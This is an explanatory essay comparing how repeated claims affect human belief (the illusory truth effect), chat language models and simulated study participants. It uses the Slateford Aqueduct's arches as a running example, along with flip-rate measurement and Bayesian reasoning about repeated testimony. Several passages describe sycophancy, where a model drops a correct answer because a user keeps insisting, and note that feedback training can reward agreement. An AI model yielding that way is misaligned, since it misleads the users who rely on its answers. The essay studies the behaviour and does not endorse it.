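# Repetition and belief change in people, in language models and in simulated people

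## Three ways a claim can be repeated to a person or a model

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, even if nobody has offered evidence for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also change their answers when a claim is repeated to them, and some researchers now use these models in place of human volunteers in studies of persuasion. But "repetition" covers several rather different situations, and a person or model swayed in one might well not be swayed in another.

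The claim "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" can illustrate the differences. The aqueduct carries the Union Canal over the Water of Leith in Edinburgh, and Canmore, a Scottish heritage record, describes it as eight-arched. The bridge is 500 feet long, so 100 arches would have only five feet each. The claim is badly wrong, but most people have never counted the arches and have no firm opinion about the number.

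### In a feed, among documents, in an argument

*Repeated exposure* means that a person meets a statement more than once without anyone making a case for it. For example, someone scrolling through a news feed might see a claim in a photo caption on Monday, in a list of odd facts on Wednesday and in a quiz on Friday, and never see anyone dispute it. If a researcher asks on Saturday how true the claim seems, the earlier encounters may have raised the rating. This may be because the repeated claim is easier to take in (processing fluency), and people can mistake that ease for a sign of truth. A researcher can build a rough equivalent for a model by pasting the three posts into its input and then asking for a rating.

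In the second situation, a *repeated passage*, the same claim appears more than once among documents that disagree. For example, someone who wants to know how many arches the aqueduct has opens three documents, of which one gives eight and two give 100. Chat assistants often encounter this because many of them use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) traces the conflicts among such passages to ambiguous names, outdated documents and false or misleading information.

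Sources do disagree about the Slateford aqueduct. A 2007 account that Canmore reproduces gives it six arches. But a model may have learned the answer for a real bridge in training, so Schuster and colleagues use fictional people, buildings and organisations in their experiments. They give the model two tables about one of these that differ in a single detail, and the model has to choose between the two values. Repeating the claim on one side of such a conflict produces a repeated passage. How much the extra copy should count depends on where it came from. Two surveyors who each counted the arches are better evidence than one, but a duplicate of a web page adds little or no evidence to the original.

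In the third situation, the user and the model disagree. A user asks a chat model about the aqueduct, and the model answers that it has eight arches. The user says it has 100, and insists again when the model repeats its answer, without offering a photograph, a source or any reasoning. This is *repeated assertion*, in which a user states a claim again after the model has answered otherwise and adds no argument. The claim comes from the person the assistant is there to help, and it contradicts an answer the model has already given. People can give in to a stubborn friend in the same position out of politeness or boredom, or because the friend sounds as if they have been to the aqueduct. None of these reasons need apply when someone sees a repeated caption in a feed.

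### What a chat model has to go on

To see why these situations may affect a model differently, one needs a rough idea of how developers make a chat model and what it has available when it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out the stages. A model is a large network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are its *weights*. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust the weights whenever it makes mistakes. With text, the task is to predict what comes next. Nobody sets out to store facts about aqueducts, but, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains, the facts a model can recite emerge as a side effect of learning to predict text. (Anthropic is the company that makes Claude.)

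Pre-training produces a base model. Developers then train it further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that fit people's preferences and penalises those that do not. This later stage matters for the quarrel about the arches because, if the people giving feedback like an assistant to agree with them, the training will reward agreement along with helpfulness and accuracy.

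An ordinary conversation does not change a trained model's weights, but the *context* changes from one answer to the next. The context is the text available to the model when it answers, including the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", as opposed to the large body of text used in training. The context can also include retrieved documents and instructions that the user never sees.

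When the user insists a second time, the model receives the first objection as part of a transcript rather than remembering it as a person would. Anthropic describes its programming interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's software sends the full conversation again with every request. The model therefore processes the question, the answer "eight", the first objection, "eight" again and the new objection afresh. The transcript may also lack the reasoning behind the earlier answers, because the interface Anthropic describes for its Claude 4 models removes reasoning generated in earlier turns.

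A claim can therefore be repeated in a model's training data or in its context. If the training data includes a thousand web pages that give the aqueduct 100 arches, each page can change the weights slightly, and those changes carry over to every user's later conversations. Developers try to remove duplicates before training, which reduces this effect somewhat. Three copies of the claim inside one context don't change the weights. They can influence the answer only through the computation that the model runs on that text, where a mechanism called attention gives some parts of the input more influence than others. If a user deletes the copies and runs the request again, the copies no longer affect the answer.

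People have no such clear division. Reading the caption on Monday slightly changes a person before they see it again on Friday, and they cannot compare the two posts side by side unless they go back and look. A model with all three posts in its context has access to every word at once and could in principle count the posts. This difference alone is a reason to be cautious about treating three copies in a prompt as equivalent to a week of scrolling. Repetition in the training data resembles the scrolling in that it leaves a lasting change, but it happens on an enormous scale and long before anyone asks the question.

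The same facts explain why a model that starts a new chat normally keeps no trace of the old one. The argument about the arches never changed the weights, and the new context does not contain it. However, companies have now added memory features that can carry information between chats. ChatGPT has kept saved notes since April 2024, and since April 2025 a background process has also drawn on past chats, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts, according to Anthropic's help pages. These features still work through the context. In Anthropic's description, the software inserts the notes before the user's first message. If someone insisted on 100 arches on Tuesday, a note of that opinion might already be in the model's context on Thursday.

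According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may also use conversations from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user switches that setting off, so a chat could in principle affect a later model's weights. In experiments, separate requests sent through a stateless interface each start without the earlier ones, but someone who tries the aqueduct question at home in an app with memory on may not get a fresh start.

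### Answers and beliefs

The dinner guest who finally mutters "fine, a hundred" has changed what they say, but most of us would guess that they haven't changed their mind. With models, too, it is useful to distinguish the *stated answer*, which is what the model outputs when someone asks, from whatever its internal states encode about the bridge.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that any beliefs a language model has would concern statistical correlations between tokens (words and pieces of words), because developers train it from start to finish to predict them. On that view, the model has no belief about the aqueduct for the user to change. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in models, is more open to the idea that models have beliefs. It acknowledges that this is debated, cites evidence that models form internal representations of things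 such as a game board, and looks for beliefs in answers that stay consistent across related questions.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a belief as a hidden quantity that any one reply reflects only noisily, and they infer it from replies to many different prompts. If a single number, the degree of belief, lets an observer predict how the model will answer a new prompt, then "belief" is at least a useful description, even if what beliefs ultimately are remains unsettled.

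In the quarrel, a researcher could apply this after the model concedes that the bridge has 100 arches, by asking it how probable it is that the bridge has more than fifty, whether it would bet on that, and what number belongs in a guidebook. If every answer shifts, the change goes further than a polite concession. If the model still gives eight for the guidebook, the concession looks shallow. Even a shift in every answer would leave open whose belief had changed, since, as Smolin and Wilder point out, one can attribute a belief to the base model or to the model in one particular conversation. In a new chat without memory, the same weights will presumably produce eight again, so "the user changed the model's belief" can be true at most of the model in the original conversation.

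### Counting changed answers

Most experiments on models record whether the stated answer changes after a user's message, which is simpler than belief. Such a change is called a *flip*, and the *flip rate* is the share of answers that flip after a given message. For example, suppose a model states the number of arches on a different bridge in each of 100 conversations. Each time, the user insists on another number, and the model is then asked for a final answer in the same fixed wording. If 30 of the answers change, the flip rate is 30%.

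The user's insistence may not have caused all 30 changes, because models usually generate text with some randomness, and a request to answer again can produce a different answer by itself. A *matched control* runs the same conversation without the message under test to show how often answers change anyway. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) create this control by deleting the user's objection and keeping every other character of the transcript, including the request for a new answer. If 12 of the 100 answers change in the control, the effect of the message is 30 − 12 = 18 percentage points.

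With several runs of each question, the same subtraction becomes an average:

Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − cᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, rᵢ is the share of runs of question i in which the answer flips after the message, and cᵢ is the share in which it changes without the message. Which message the researcher deletes depends on the effect being measured. To measure what a *second* objection adds, the researcher has to keep the first objection and the model's reply in the control and delete only the second. Deleting both would give the combined effect of the two objections, which might come entirely from the first.

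Even after the subtraction, some flips may be good, because in some of the 100 conversations the model's number was presumably wrong and the user's right. Huang and Zhang complain that a single flip rate counts such corrections together with capitulations. *Sycophancy* is a narrower term for a model's tendency to side with the user's stated view where the evidence does not support it. It would include moving from eight arches to 100 because the user keeps insisting, but not correcting 100 to eight or changing an answer after the user produces a sound survey of the bridge. Sycophancy also does not require a flip, since a model's first answer may already agree with a user who opens the chat by saying that the aqueduct has 100 arches.

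A *simulated participant* is a language model that a researcher instructs to answer as a person in a study would. The researcher might describe a retired teacher from Leith, include the news feed with its three mentions of the 100 arches, and ask how true she finds the claim on a scale from one to six. The model's reply is something like a guess at what such a person would answer, rather than a person's rating or the model's own answer about the bridge. It is useful to a psychologist only if it changes when real people's ratings change, and by about as much.

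The claim can seem more true to a person after a week of scrolling, a model can choose the number given in two of three documents, and another model can abandon "eight" because a user keeps pressing the point. All three have moved towards 100 arches. Is this one effect of repetition or several? Does anything that happens in the models match what happens in people?

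## What repetition does to human belief

In the first experiment on the illusory truth effect, reported in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), college students rated how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. The statements covered politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and few of the students would have known the answers. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) quotes two of the statements: that lithium is the lightest of all metals, which is true, and that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials, which is false (it is a rodent). The students rated a second list two weeks later and a third two weeks after that. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the other 40 on each list were new.

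The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 on a seven-point scale to 4.6 and then 4.7, and ratings rose for both true and false statements. Ratings of the new statements stayed flat, so the students were not just giving higher ratings with practice. The increase of half a point was small, but the students had been given no new reason to believe the capybara claim and had had weeks to forget it.

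### How large the effect is

Researchers have since measured the effect in two ways, by comparing a statement's rating at the second encounter with its rating at the first, or by comparing the ratings of repeated statements with those of new ones. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled 51 studies and looked at both. The gap between repeated and new statements was about half a standard deviation, or a Cohen's d of about 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores, which lets researchers combine studies that used different scales.

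Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, gathered the individual answers from 59 studies of 12,249 people. A running meta-analysis on the TED website, covering 49 studies from 26 publications, puts the effect at 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.84), which is higher than the 2010 estimate. According to the site, this analysis is illustrative and covers only studies whose data are public. Such studies may differ from the rest, so the higher figure doesn't show that the 2010 estimate was too low.

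Cohen's d can also mislead readers about how much repetition changed people's ratings. Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, put eight data sets on a common scale from −1 to 1. In one of them, 33 people rated repeated statements 0.11 higher on average, and d was 1.14. In another, 139 people rated them 0.28 higher, more than twice as much, but d was 0.78. The smaller group had the larger d because d divides the average difference by how much that difference varies between people, and the 33 people varied much less in how strongly repetition affected them.

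Lesche and Stump estimate that repetition raises raw truth ratings by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.4 of a point on a scale from 1 to 6. In studies that made people choose between "true" and "false", repetition multiplied the odds of "true" by 1.87. Someone with a 50% chance of calling a new statement true would have about a 65% chance of calling it true if it were repeated.

People vary a good deal around these averages. In Lesche and Stump's analysis of rating scales, the effect had a standard deviation of 0.10 between people, which is larger than the average effect. If individual effects follow a bell curve with that average and spread, about a fifth of people would trust a repeated statement less than a new one. Some low scores in any experiment will be noise, so Schnuerch and colleagues compared a statistical model that allowed true negative effects with models that did not.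 Across 1,105 participants, they found reliable negative effects in five of the eight data sets, always in a minority of people. They doubt that the process that raises most people's ratings could also lower other people's.

Differences between people in their susceptibility to repetition seem fairly stable. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) tested 113 people in one experiment and 430 in another, each over five sessions spanning 33 days. They describe this susceptibility as trait-like.

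### The second encounter adds the most

Ten earlier encounters with a statement add far less than ten times the 0.4 of a point that one adds. Hassan and Barber showed people obscure trivia one statement at a time, for four seconds each, and asked how interesting each one was. Some statements came up once and others many times, in random order. A week later, they rated the old statements and an equal number of new ones for truth, from one to six. The first experiment had 51 people in its final sample and up to nine viewings, and the second had 57 people and up to 27 viewings.

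| Viewings a week earlier | Average truth rating, first experiment | Average truth rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, a single viewing added 0.62 points. The next eight viewings together added 0.52, and the eighteen after that added 0.09, too little to distinguish from chance. Hassan and Barber say that the second encounter adds the most because they count the rating itself as an encounter, so a statement viewed once before was on its second.

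They describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that the rating rises with the logarithm of one plus the number of viewings. In both experiments, a logarithmic curve fit people's ratings better than a straight line, the only other shape they tested. But the average ratings seem to flatten even faster than a logarithm would. On a logarithmic curve, nine viewings should raise the rating a little over three times as much as one viewing. In the second experiment, they raised it less than twice as much (1.14 points against 0.62).

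All the statements in these experiments were true, because Hassan and Barber did not want to leave people with false beliefs. That probably matters little for the shape of the curve, since participants mostly could not tell whether the statements were true, and Hasher and colleagues had found the same rise for true and false statements. The setting may matter more, because the sentences appeared in black text on a white screen with no sign that anyone wanted the reader to believe them. Hassan and Barber contrast this with a study by Koch and Zerback, who placed the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty up to seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. Repetition made the claim more believable in one respect, but readers also trusted the founder less and saw the repetition as an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief in the claim. An advertiser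 or politician who repeats a slogan eighty times could easily provoke the same reaction, in addition to gaining less belief from each later repetition.

### When people know better

Repetition can make a false claim more believable even to people who know the correct answer. Psychologists long assumed that the effect was confined to claims people could not check against their own knowledge. Lisa Fazio and three colleagues tested this assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), using well-known and obscure facts, and found that repetition raised truth ratings for both. The claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots became more credible even among people who could name the kilt when asked.

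Such studies tested people's knowledge after showing them the false statements. Reading that Scots wear saris might itself make someone fail the later question about kilts, so the researchers could have classed people as not knowing something they had known before the experiment. Fazio (2020), in *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, tested knowledge first and still found the effect.

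Experiments tend to find that repetition increases perceived truth most for ambiguous statements and less for obvious truths and falsehoods. *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, 2019) uses a simulation and a preregistered experiment to argue that this pattern comes from the rating task. Its statements included the absurd claim that the Earth is a perfect square.

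A floor on ratings can hide an effect of repetition. Suppose that people's sense of how plausible a statement is follows a bell curve, that each person answers "true" when it passes a fixed threshold, and that repetition raises it by 0.3 of a standard deviation for everyone. If a statement's average plausibility is exactly at the threshold, the share of people who answer "true" rises from 50% to 62%. If the average is two standard deviations below the threshold, the same push raises the share only from 2.3% to 4.5%. A six-point scale has a similar limit, because a reader who becomes slightly less sure that the Earth isn't square will still choose 1, the lowest rating.

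*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) re-examined the 2015 study's comparison of two models of how people judge a statement. In the first, people search their memory and rely on how easily the statement reads only if they recall nothing relevant. In the second, they can judge by ease of reading before searching their memory. The second model had fitted the data better. But the 2015 version of the first model had more unknown quantities than the data could determine, and it assumed that people recall a relevant fact equally readily whether a statement contradicts it or agrees with it. Once both problems were fixed, the two models fitted seven existing data sets about equally well.

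The models disagree most about well-known falsehoods. Let k be the chance that the contrary fact comes to mind, in which case the person answers "false" however familiar the statement is. Let b be the amount by which repetition raises the chance of a "true" answer when nothing comes to mind. In the memory-first model, the overall effect of repetition on a false statement is

(1 − k) × b

If b is 15 percentage points and k is 0.9, only 1.5 points of the effect remain. In the ease-first model, better knowledge does not shrink the effect in this way, because repetition can lead a person to answer "true" before consulting what they know.

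*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* tested these predictions on 198 people, who rated 60 statements for interest and then judged 120 statements as true or false. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations on true statements, 0.25 on plausible false ones and 0.17 on implausible false ones. The memory-first model fitted these results well and the ease-first model did not. In a second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg read a hint before each statement. For example, before a statement about which aircraft has no engine, some students read that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Useful hints made the students far better at telling true statements from false ones, but the effect of repetition was about as large with useful hints as with irrelevant ones. The memory-first model again fitted better than the ease-first model, but this time neither fitted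 well.

So the case that knowledge protects people from the effect of repetition is weaker than the comparison of models might suggest. The floor would produce a smaller effect on implausible falsehoods anyway. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* also tries an ease-first model in which repetition gives implausible statements a smaller boost, and that model fits badly too. But none of the paper's models includes a graded sense of plausibility with a threshold, as in the arithmetic above. Even in these experiments, repetition somewhat increased belief in implausible falsehoods.

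Fresh and specific memories may protect people better than general knowledge does. In *The Effects of Repetition on Truth Judgments and Confidence*, Saniz Balderrama, Eskenazi and Oğuz Taşbaş (2024) showed people a video and then statements about it, some of them repeated up to four times. Repetition made people more inclined to accept true statements and statements that the video gave no way to check. It did not change their judgments of the false statements, but it made them more confident in those judgments. This suggests that someone who counted the Slateford Aqueduct's eight arches this morning might reject the claim that it has 100 however often they saw it, while someone who learned the number at school could be easier to persuade.

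### Headlines, advertisements and the question people ask first

Trivia is convenient for experimenters, but the practical worry is that repetition could lead people to believe political lies or trust dubious products. In 2018, Pennycook and colleagues tested the effect with fake news headlines from the 2016 US presidential election. According to Hassan and Barber, people who had already seen a headline were more likely to believe it, even if it clashed with their politics or was clearly tagged as false. Lesche and Stump's database includes two samples from that work with more than 900 people each, which is large for this field.

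In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) wrote claims about products from invented brands. They labelled each claim as advertising or as the result of a scientific study, or left it unlabelled. In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 of these claims. Advertising made up 60% of the claims for half the participants and 20% for the other half. After about a minute of arithmetic, everyone rated the 60 old claims and 60 new ones for truth, without labels.

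People rated the repeated claims as truer than the new ones. Whether advertisements had dominated the list made no detectable difference, and people did not rate claims first labelled as advertising significantly lower than the other repeated claims. An accurate advertising label seems to have little effect on belief once the reader sees the claim again without it.

In the second experiment, 519 new participants had to judge how true each claim was when they first read it. The illusory truth effect disappeared. Participants rated repeated and new claims similarly, and they now rated claims that had carried an advertising label slightly lower than other repeated claims. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remembered their earlier verdict and relied on that instead of familiarity. The comparison between the experiments is a little weaker than a single experiment would be, because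 they recruited the two groups separately rather than randomly assigning people to read or to judge. But the materials and procedure were otherwise the same, and earlier studies had found the same result.

Focusing on accuracy can also reduce the effect without eliminating it. Hassan and Barber cite work in which people who checked statements as they read them showed a smaller effect, at least when they knew enough to check them. Bell and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people that many of the statements were false reduced the effect substantially. Such warnings affect how the reader approaches the whole list, whereas a small label on one advertisement is easy to read and then forget.

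Forgetting may explain why the original 1977 study found the effect. Hasher and colleagues had their students rate truth from the first session, which should have prevented the effect if Bell and colleagues are right. It probably appeared anyway because the sessions were two weeks apart. Bell and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, the effect returned after a one-week delay even though people had judged truth at the first encounter. After a week, a person may have forgotten deciding that the capybara claim was wrong but still find it familiar.

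When people have only read the statements, a longer wait seems to weaken the effect, though the evidence is less consistent. Dechêne and colleagues found little sign that delay mattered across the studies they pooled, but *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, which analysed response times as well as answers, found that the effects of repetition diminished as the interval grew. Hassan and Barber still found a clear effect after a week. Long delays are uncommon in this research. In Lesche and Stump's database, 73% of the rating sessions took place on the same day as the first reading, after an average gap of about four minutes.

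### Signatures of the effect

Repetition also makes people like things more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which liking rose for about the first 62 exposures and then declined. Most of the experiments above asked only about truth in the final session, so they can't show whether the same people would also have rated the repeated statements as more important or better written. To separate the two effects, researchers have to ask for a second rating unrelated to truth and check that truth ratings rise by more.

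With that proviso, the human experiments give six signatures by which to recognise the effect elsewhere:

1. It is graded and small. An average rating moves by roughly a tenth of the scale, far less than the distance between "definitely false" and "definitely true".
2. It is specific to truth. The rise in truth ratings should exceed any general rise in ratings such as liking or importance.
3. It diminishes with each repetition. The second encounter adds the most, and after about nine viewings further ones add almost nothing.
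4. It lasts beyond the session. People still rate repeated statements as truer a week later, when the text is no longer in front of them.
5. A focus on accuracy weakens it. Judging a statement's truth at the first encounter can remove the effect, at least when the second rating follows soon afterwards.
6. It needs no one who insists. A sentence on a screen is enough, and an obvious attempt to persuade can work against it.

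## Why repetition persuades people, and when it should

Psychologists disagree about why the capybara claim seems truer the second time people encounter it. Some attribute the effect to how easy the sentence is to read, others to what the reader remembers, and some think people are mostly right to believe a claim more when they encounter it again. This disagreement matters for the comparison with language models because a model may have nothing like a feeling of ease, but it could have learned from its training text that claims which appear often tend to be true.

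### Ease of reading

The best-known explanation is processing fluency, the ease of reading that people can mistake for a sign of truth. Schwarz (2023) describes a similar mistake about beauty. People find an object more beautiful when it is easy to perceive, even if the ease comes from something incidental.

If ease of reading persuades people, anything that makes a sentence easier to read should make it seem truer, even on a first reading. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this on 229 undergraduates, using 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile". Some appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones more often. Repetition played no part,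 so the colour seems to have made the difference.

More recently, however, Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies with statements in high or low colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they were no more likely to call those statements true. A sudden switch from hard-to-read to easy-to-read statements made no difference either, although an earlier study had found that it did. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published ones, the effect of colour contrast on truth judgments looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

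The fluency account could still be right, because repetition may make a sentence feel much easier than a change of colour does. A reviewer of Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, makes this point in the published *Peer Review File* (2026). For a fair comparison, researchers would need a repetition and a colour change that make a sentence feel equally easy. The same reviewer notes that repetition has a larger effect when people judge a mix of repeated and new claims than when they judge only repeated ones. This fits the fluency account if people notice ease mainly by contrast with claims that feel harder.

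Easy reading is also pleasant, so perhaps people call a repeated sentence true because it feels good. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011), in *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*, wrote cheerful and grim versions of the same made-up facts. For example, one version said that over 100 people a year succeed in climbing a certain mountain, and the other said that over 100 die trying. Repetition made both kinds seem truer, and the cheerful ones gained no more than the grim ones. This counts against the idea, though happy content may not feel good in quite the same way as easy reading.

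### Remembering the claim but not the source

A statement can seem familiar to people, and they can separately remember who said it. In 1992, Begg, Anas and Farinacci paired some statements with a credible source and others with a discredited one, then used people's later judgments to separate the influence of familiarity from that of remembering the source, as Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach (2021) explain in *Truth by Repetition … without repetition*.

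The method rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a person remembers the source with probability r and follows it, answering "true" if the source was credible and "false" if it was not. If the person has forgotten the source, they go by familiarity and answer "true" with probability f. The chances of a "true" answer are then:

Credible source: r + (1 − r) × f

Discredited source: (1 − r) × f

The difference between the two rates is r. If people call 70% of the credible source's statements true and 40% of the discredited source's, r is 0.3 and f is about 0.57. If r drops to 0.1 a few weeks later and the statements feel just as familiar, so f is unchanged, people will call about 51% of the discredited source's statements true, up from 40%, although nobody has said anything more in their favour.

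On this account, repetition makes readers believe a liar's claims more when they forget who made them. The results of *Reading is believing* fit this. Undergraduates read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source, and repetition made statements from both seem more valid. This happened when the students remembered little of the statements or of who had made them, and even when they had learned before reading that the source was unreliable.

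It would count against this account if repetition still raised belief among people who remembered that a claim came from a bad source. Unkelbach and colleagues came close to testing this. Students read 60 statements, did something else for 15 minutes and then judged 120, half of them new. Students who had no information about the first list called 72% of its neutral but false statements true, against 39% of comparable new ones. Another group, who were told just before the judgments that everything on the first list had been false, called only 19% of the old statements true, and 61% of the new ones. Their task was easier than judging claims in daily life, however, because they only had to recognise a statement to reject it and did not have to remember which of many people had said it.

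Familiarity may consist partly of links in memory between the things a statement mentions. *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect* (Unkelbach and Rom, 2017) proposes that people judge a statement by what its parts refer to in memory and how well those references fit together. A sentence about Slateford's aqueduct refers to very little for someone who has never heard of Slateford. Reading it once links the name, the bridge and the number of arches in memory. On this account, the sentence seems truer on a second reading because those links already exist.

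In three of Unkelbach and Rom's experiments, both the amount and the coherence of these references affected how true a repeated statement seemed. In a fourth, people were also more likely to believe *new* statements that shared references with earlier ones. Someone who had read about the aqueduct's arches might therefore be more likely to believe a claim about its builder. Fluency could also explain this result, since a reader who has already met the name Slateford will read the new sentence more easily. A fifth experiment was a stricter test of the theory because it created conditions in which repetition should make no difference if the theory is right.

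These accounts overlap a good deal. Mattavelli and colleagues describe linked references as also contributing to recognition, familiarity and fluency, which would help explain why repetition usually has a bigger effect than colour does.

### A sign that people learn to trust

None of this explains why ease or familiarity should suggest truth rather than falsehood. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach proposes that people learn the connection because statements that are easy to process do tend to be true. One reason might be that people who know how many arches a bridge has all give the same number, while those who are wrong give many different ones, so the right number comes up most often.

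If people learned to associate ease with truth, they should also be able to learn to associate it with falsehood. In one of Unkelbach's experiments, a training phase changed how ease and truth went together, and the usual effect reversed. In another, colour contrast made some statements easier to read, and participants learned that these tended to be false. Afterwards they also distrusted statements that were easy to process because they had seen them before.

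But *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, which repeated this kind of training, found that a reversal learned with colours did not carry over to repetition. People were also slower to stop treating repetition as a sign of truth when the training itself used repetition. Perhaps a short laboratory session can change how people interpret blue and yellow text but has much less effect on what a lifetime of experience has taught them about repetition. Even so, the meaning of repetition can depend on the setting. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* found that repetition can make information seem more fake as well as more true, which is hard to explain if ease of processing simply makes everything more attractive.

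People may also reason deliberately about repetition. Mattavelli and colleagues had half their participants follow the usual procedure of reading a list of statements, then rating a mixture of old and new ones. The other half saw each statement only once, below a line saying whether it had appeared in a reading phase that other people had supposedly completed. Across two experiments with 357 people, seeing a statement twice had an effect of 0.42 standard deviations, and merely being told it had been repeated had an effect of 0.18.

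The line of text produced a bit under half the usual effect without any repeated reading. That number needs some caution, because the first experiment was inconclusive on its own and the instructions asked people to answer as they would have if they had been through the reading phase. Some may have been guessing how repetition affects people rather than using repetition as a clue to the truth.

Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, take up a narrower question, which is whether repetition gives every statement the same push. They turn the threshold idea from the previous section into an equation:

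P("true") = Φ((p + f − 0.5) / 0.5)

Here p is how plausible the statement seems, f is the push from repetition (zero for a new statement), and Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. They compared four versions, one in which f was the same for every statement and three in which it was largest for plausible, implausible or middling ones.

The constant push was the best supported of the four versions in both data sets. Someone who began by considering the four equally likely would end up at least 98% confident in it. The estimated push would raise the share of people who believe a statement from 50% to about 55% in one data set and about 63% in the other.

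I would not put the confidence quite that high.

A second comparison, which tested how well each version predicts answers not used to fit it, also ranked the constant push first, but its lead over the runner-up was less than 1.5 times the standard error of that lead. Whether the push counts as constant also depends on using the bell-curve scale. On a different scale, the same numbers would show repetition having a larger effect on very plausible and very implausible statements.

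Aktepe and Heck use Bayesian statistics but do not assume that people reason by Bayes' theorem. Still, a constant effect of repetition is roughly what we would see if people treated repetition as weak evidence, because evidence of a given strength multiplies the odds of any claim by the same factor. We therefore can't tell from a constant effect whether people are making a mistake or a sensible inference.

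### When a repeated claim is evidence

Suppose a listener believes the Slateford Aqueduct has eight arches, with odds of 9 to 1 (a probability of 0.9). For simplicity, the only alternative is six, the number in the 2007 account. Then someone who has been to the bridge says it has six.

How much the listener's belief should change depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier this witness is to say "six" if the bridge has six arches than if it has eight. Under Bayes' theorem, the listener should divide the odds on eight by that ratio. If the ratio is 3, the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1. Each further witness who says "six" divides them by 3 again, provided the witnesses are independent, meaning that their mistakes are unrelated.

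| What the listener hears | Odds on eight arches | Probability of eight arches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| One witness | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Two independent witnesses | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Three independent witnesses | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |
| One witness, three times | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |

Three independent witnesses should change a listener's mind more than one witness who says the same thing three times. Someone who has said "six" once will presumably say it again whether or not it is right, so the second and third statements have a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the listener's belief any further. The same is true when three people all read the number on one web page.

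Insistence is still some evidence that a witness is right, because a person who guessed may back down when challenged, while a person who counted the arches probably won't. Suppose that witnesses who are right stand by their answer 90% of the time and witnesses who are wrong do so 60% of the time. The second "six" then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the probability of eight arches falls from 0.75 to 0.67. Witnesses who have stood by their answer once are more likely to do so again, whether or not they are right, so a third "six" is weaker evidence. If the figures are now 95% and 85%, the probability falls only to 0.64, which is still far above 0.25.

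Insistence can also show that the witness is sincere, since a second "six" removes any suspicion of a joke or a slip of the tongue. But once the listener is sure that the witness means it, further repetition adds no evidence beyond one sincere person's count of the arches. To add more, the witness would have to count again or explain how they know. And if the people who insist most are often the ones who know least, insistence should make the listener *more* confident in eight.

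Most people don't do these sums, but a rule of thumb such as "believe what sounds familiar" might give similar results. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) use Bayes' theorem to ask when such a rule is justified. Ease of reading is evidence for a statement only if true statements are easy to read more often than false ones. Trusting familiarity can work well for someone whose acquaintances mostly repeat true things, but it will mislead someone who mostly hears copied rumours.

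*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (Orchinik, Rand and Bhui, 2024) presents a model in which believing repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate, if the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. Intuitively, an honest source with many facts to report is unlikely to make the same accidental error twice. The model treats each repetition as something like a fresh report, so it fits a newspaper that returns to a story better than a friend who keeps repeating the same claim.

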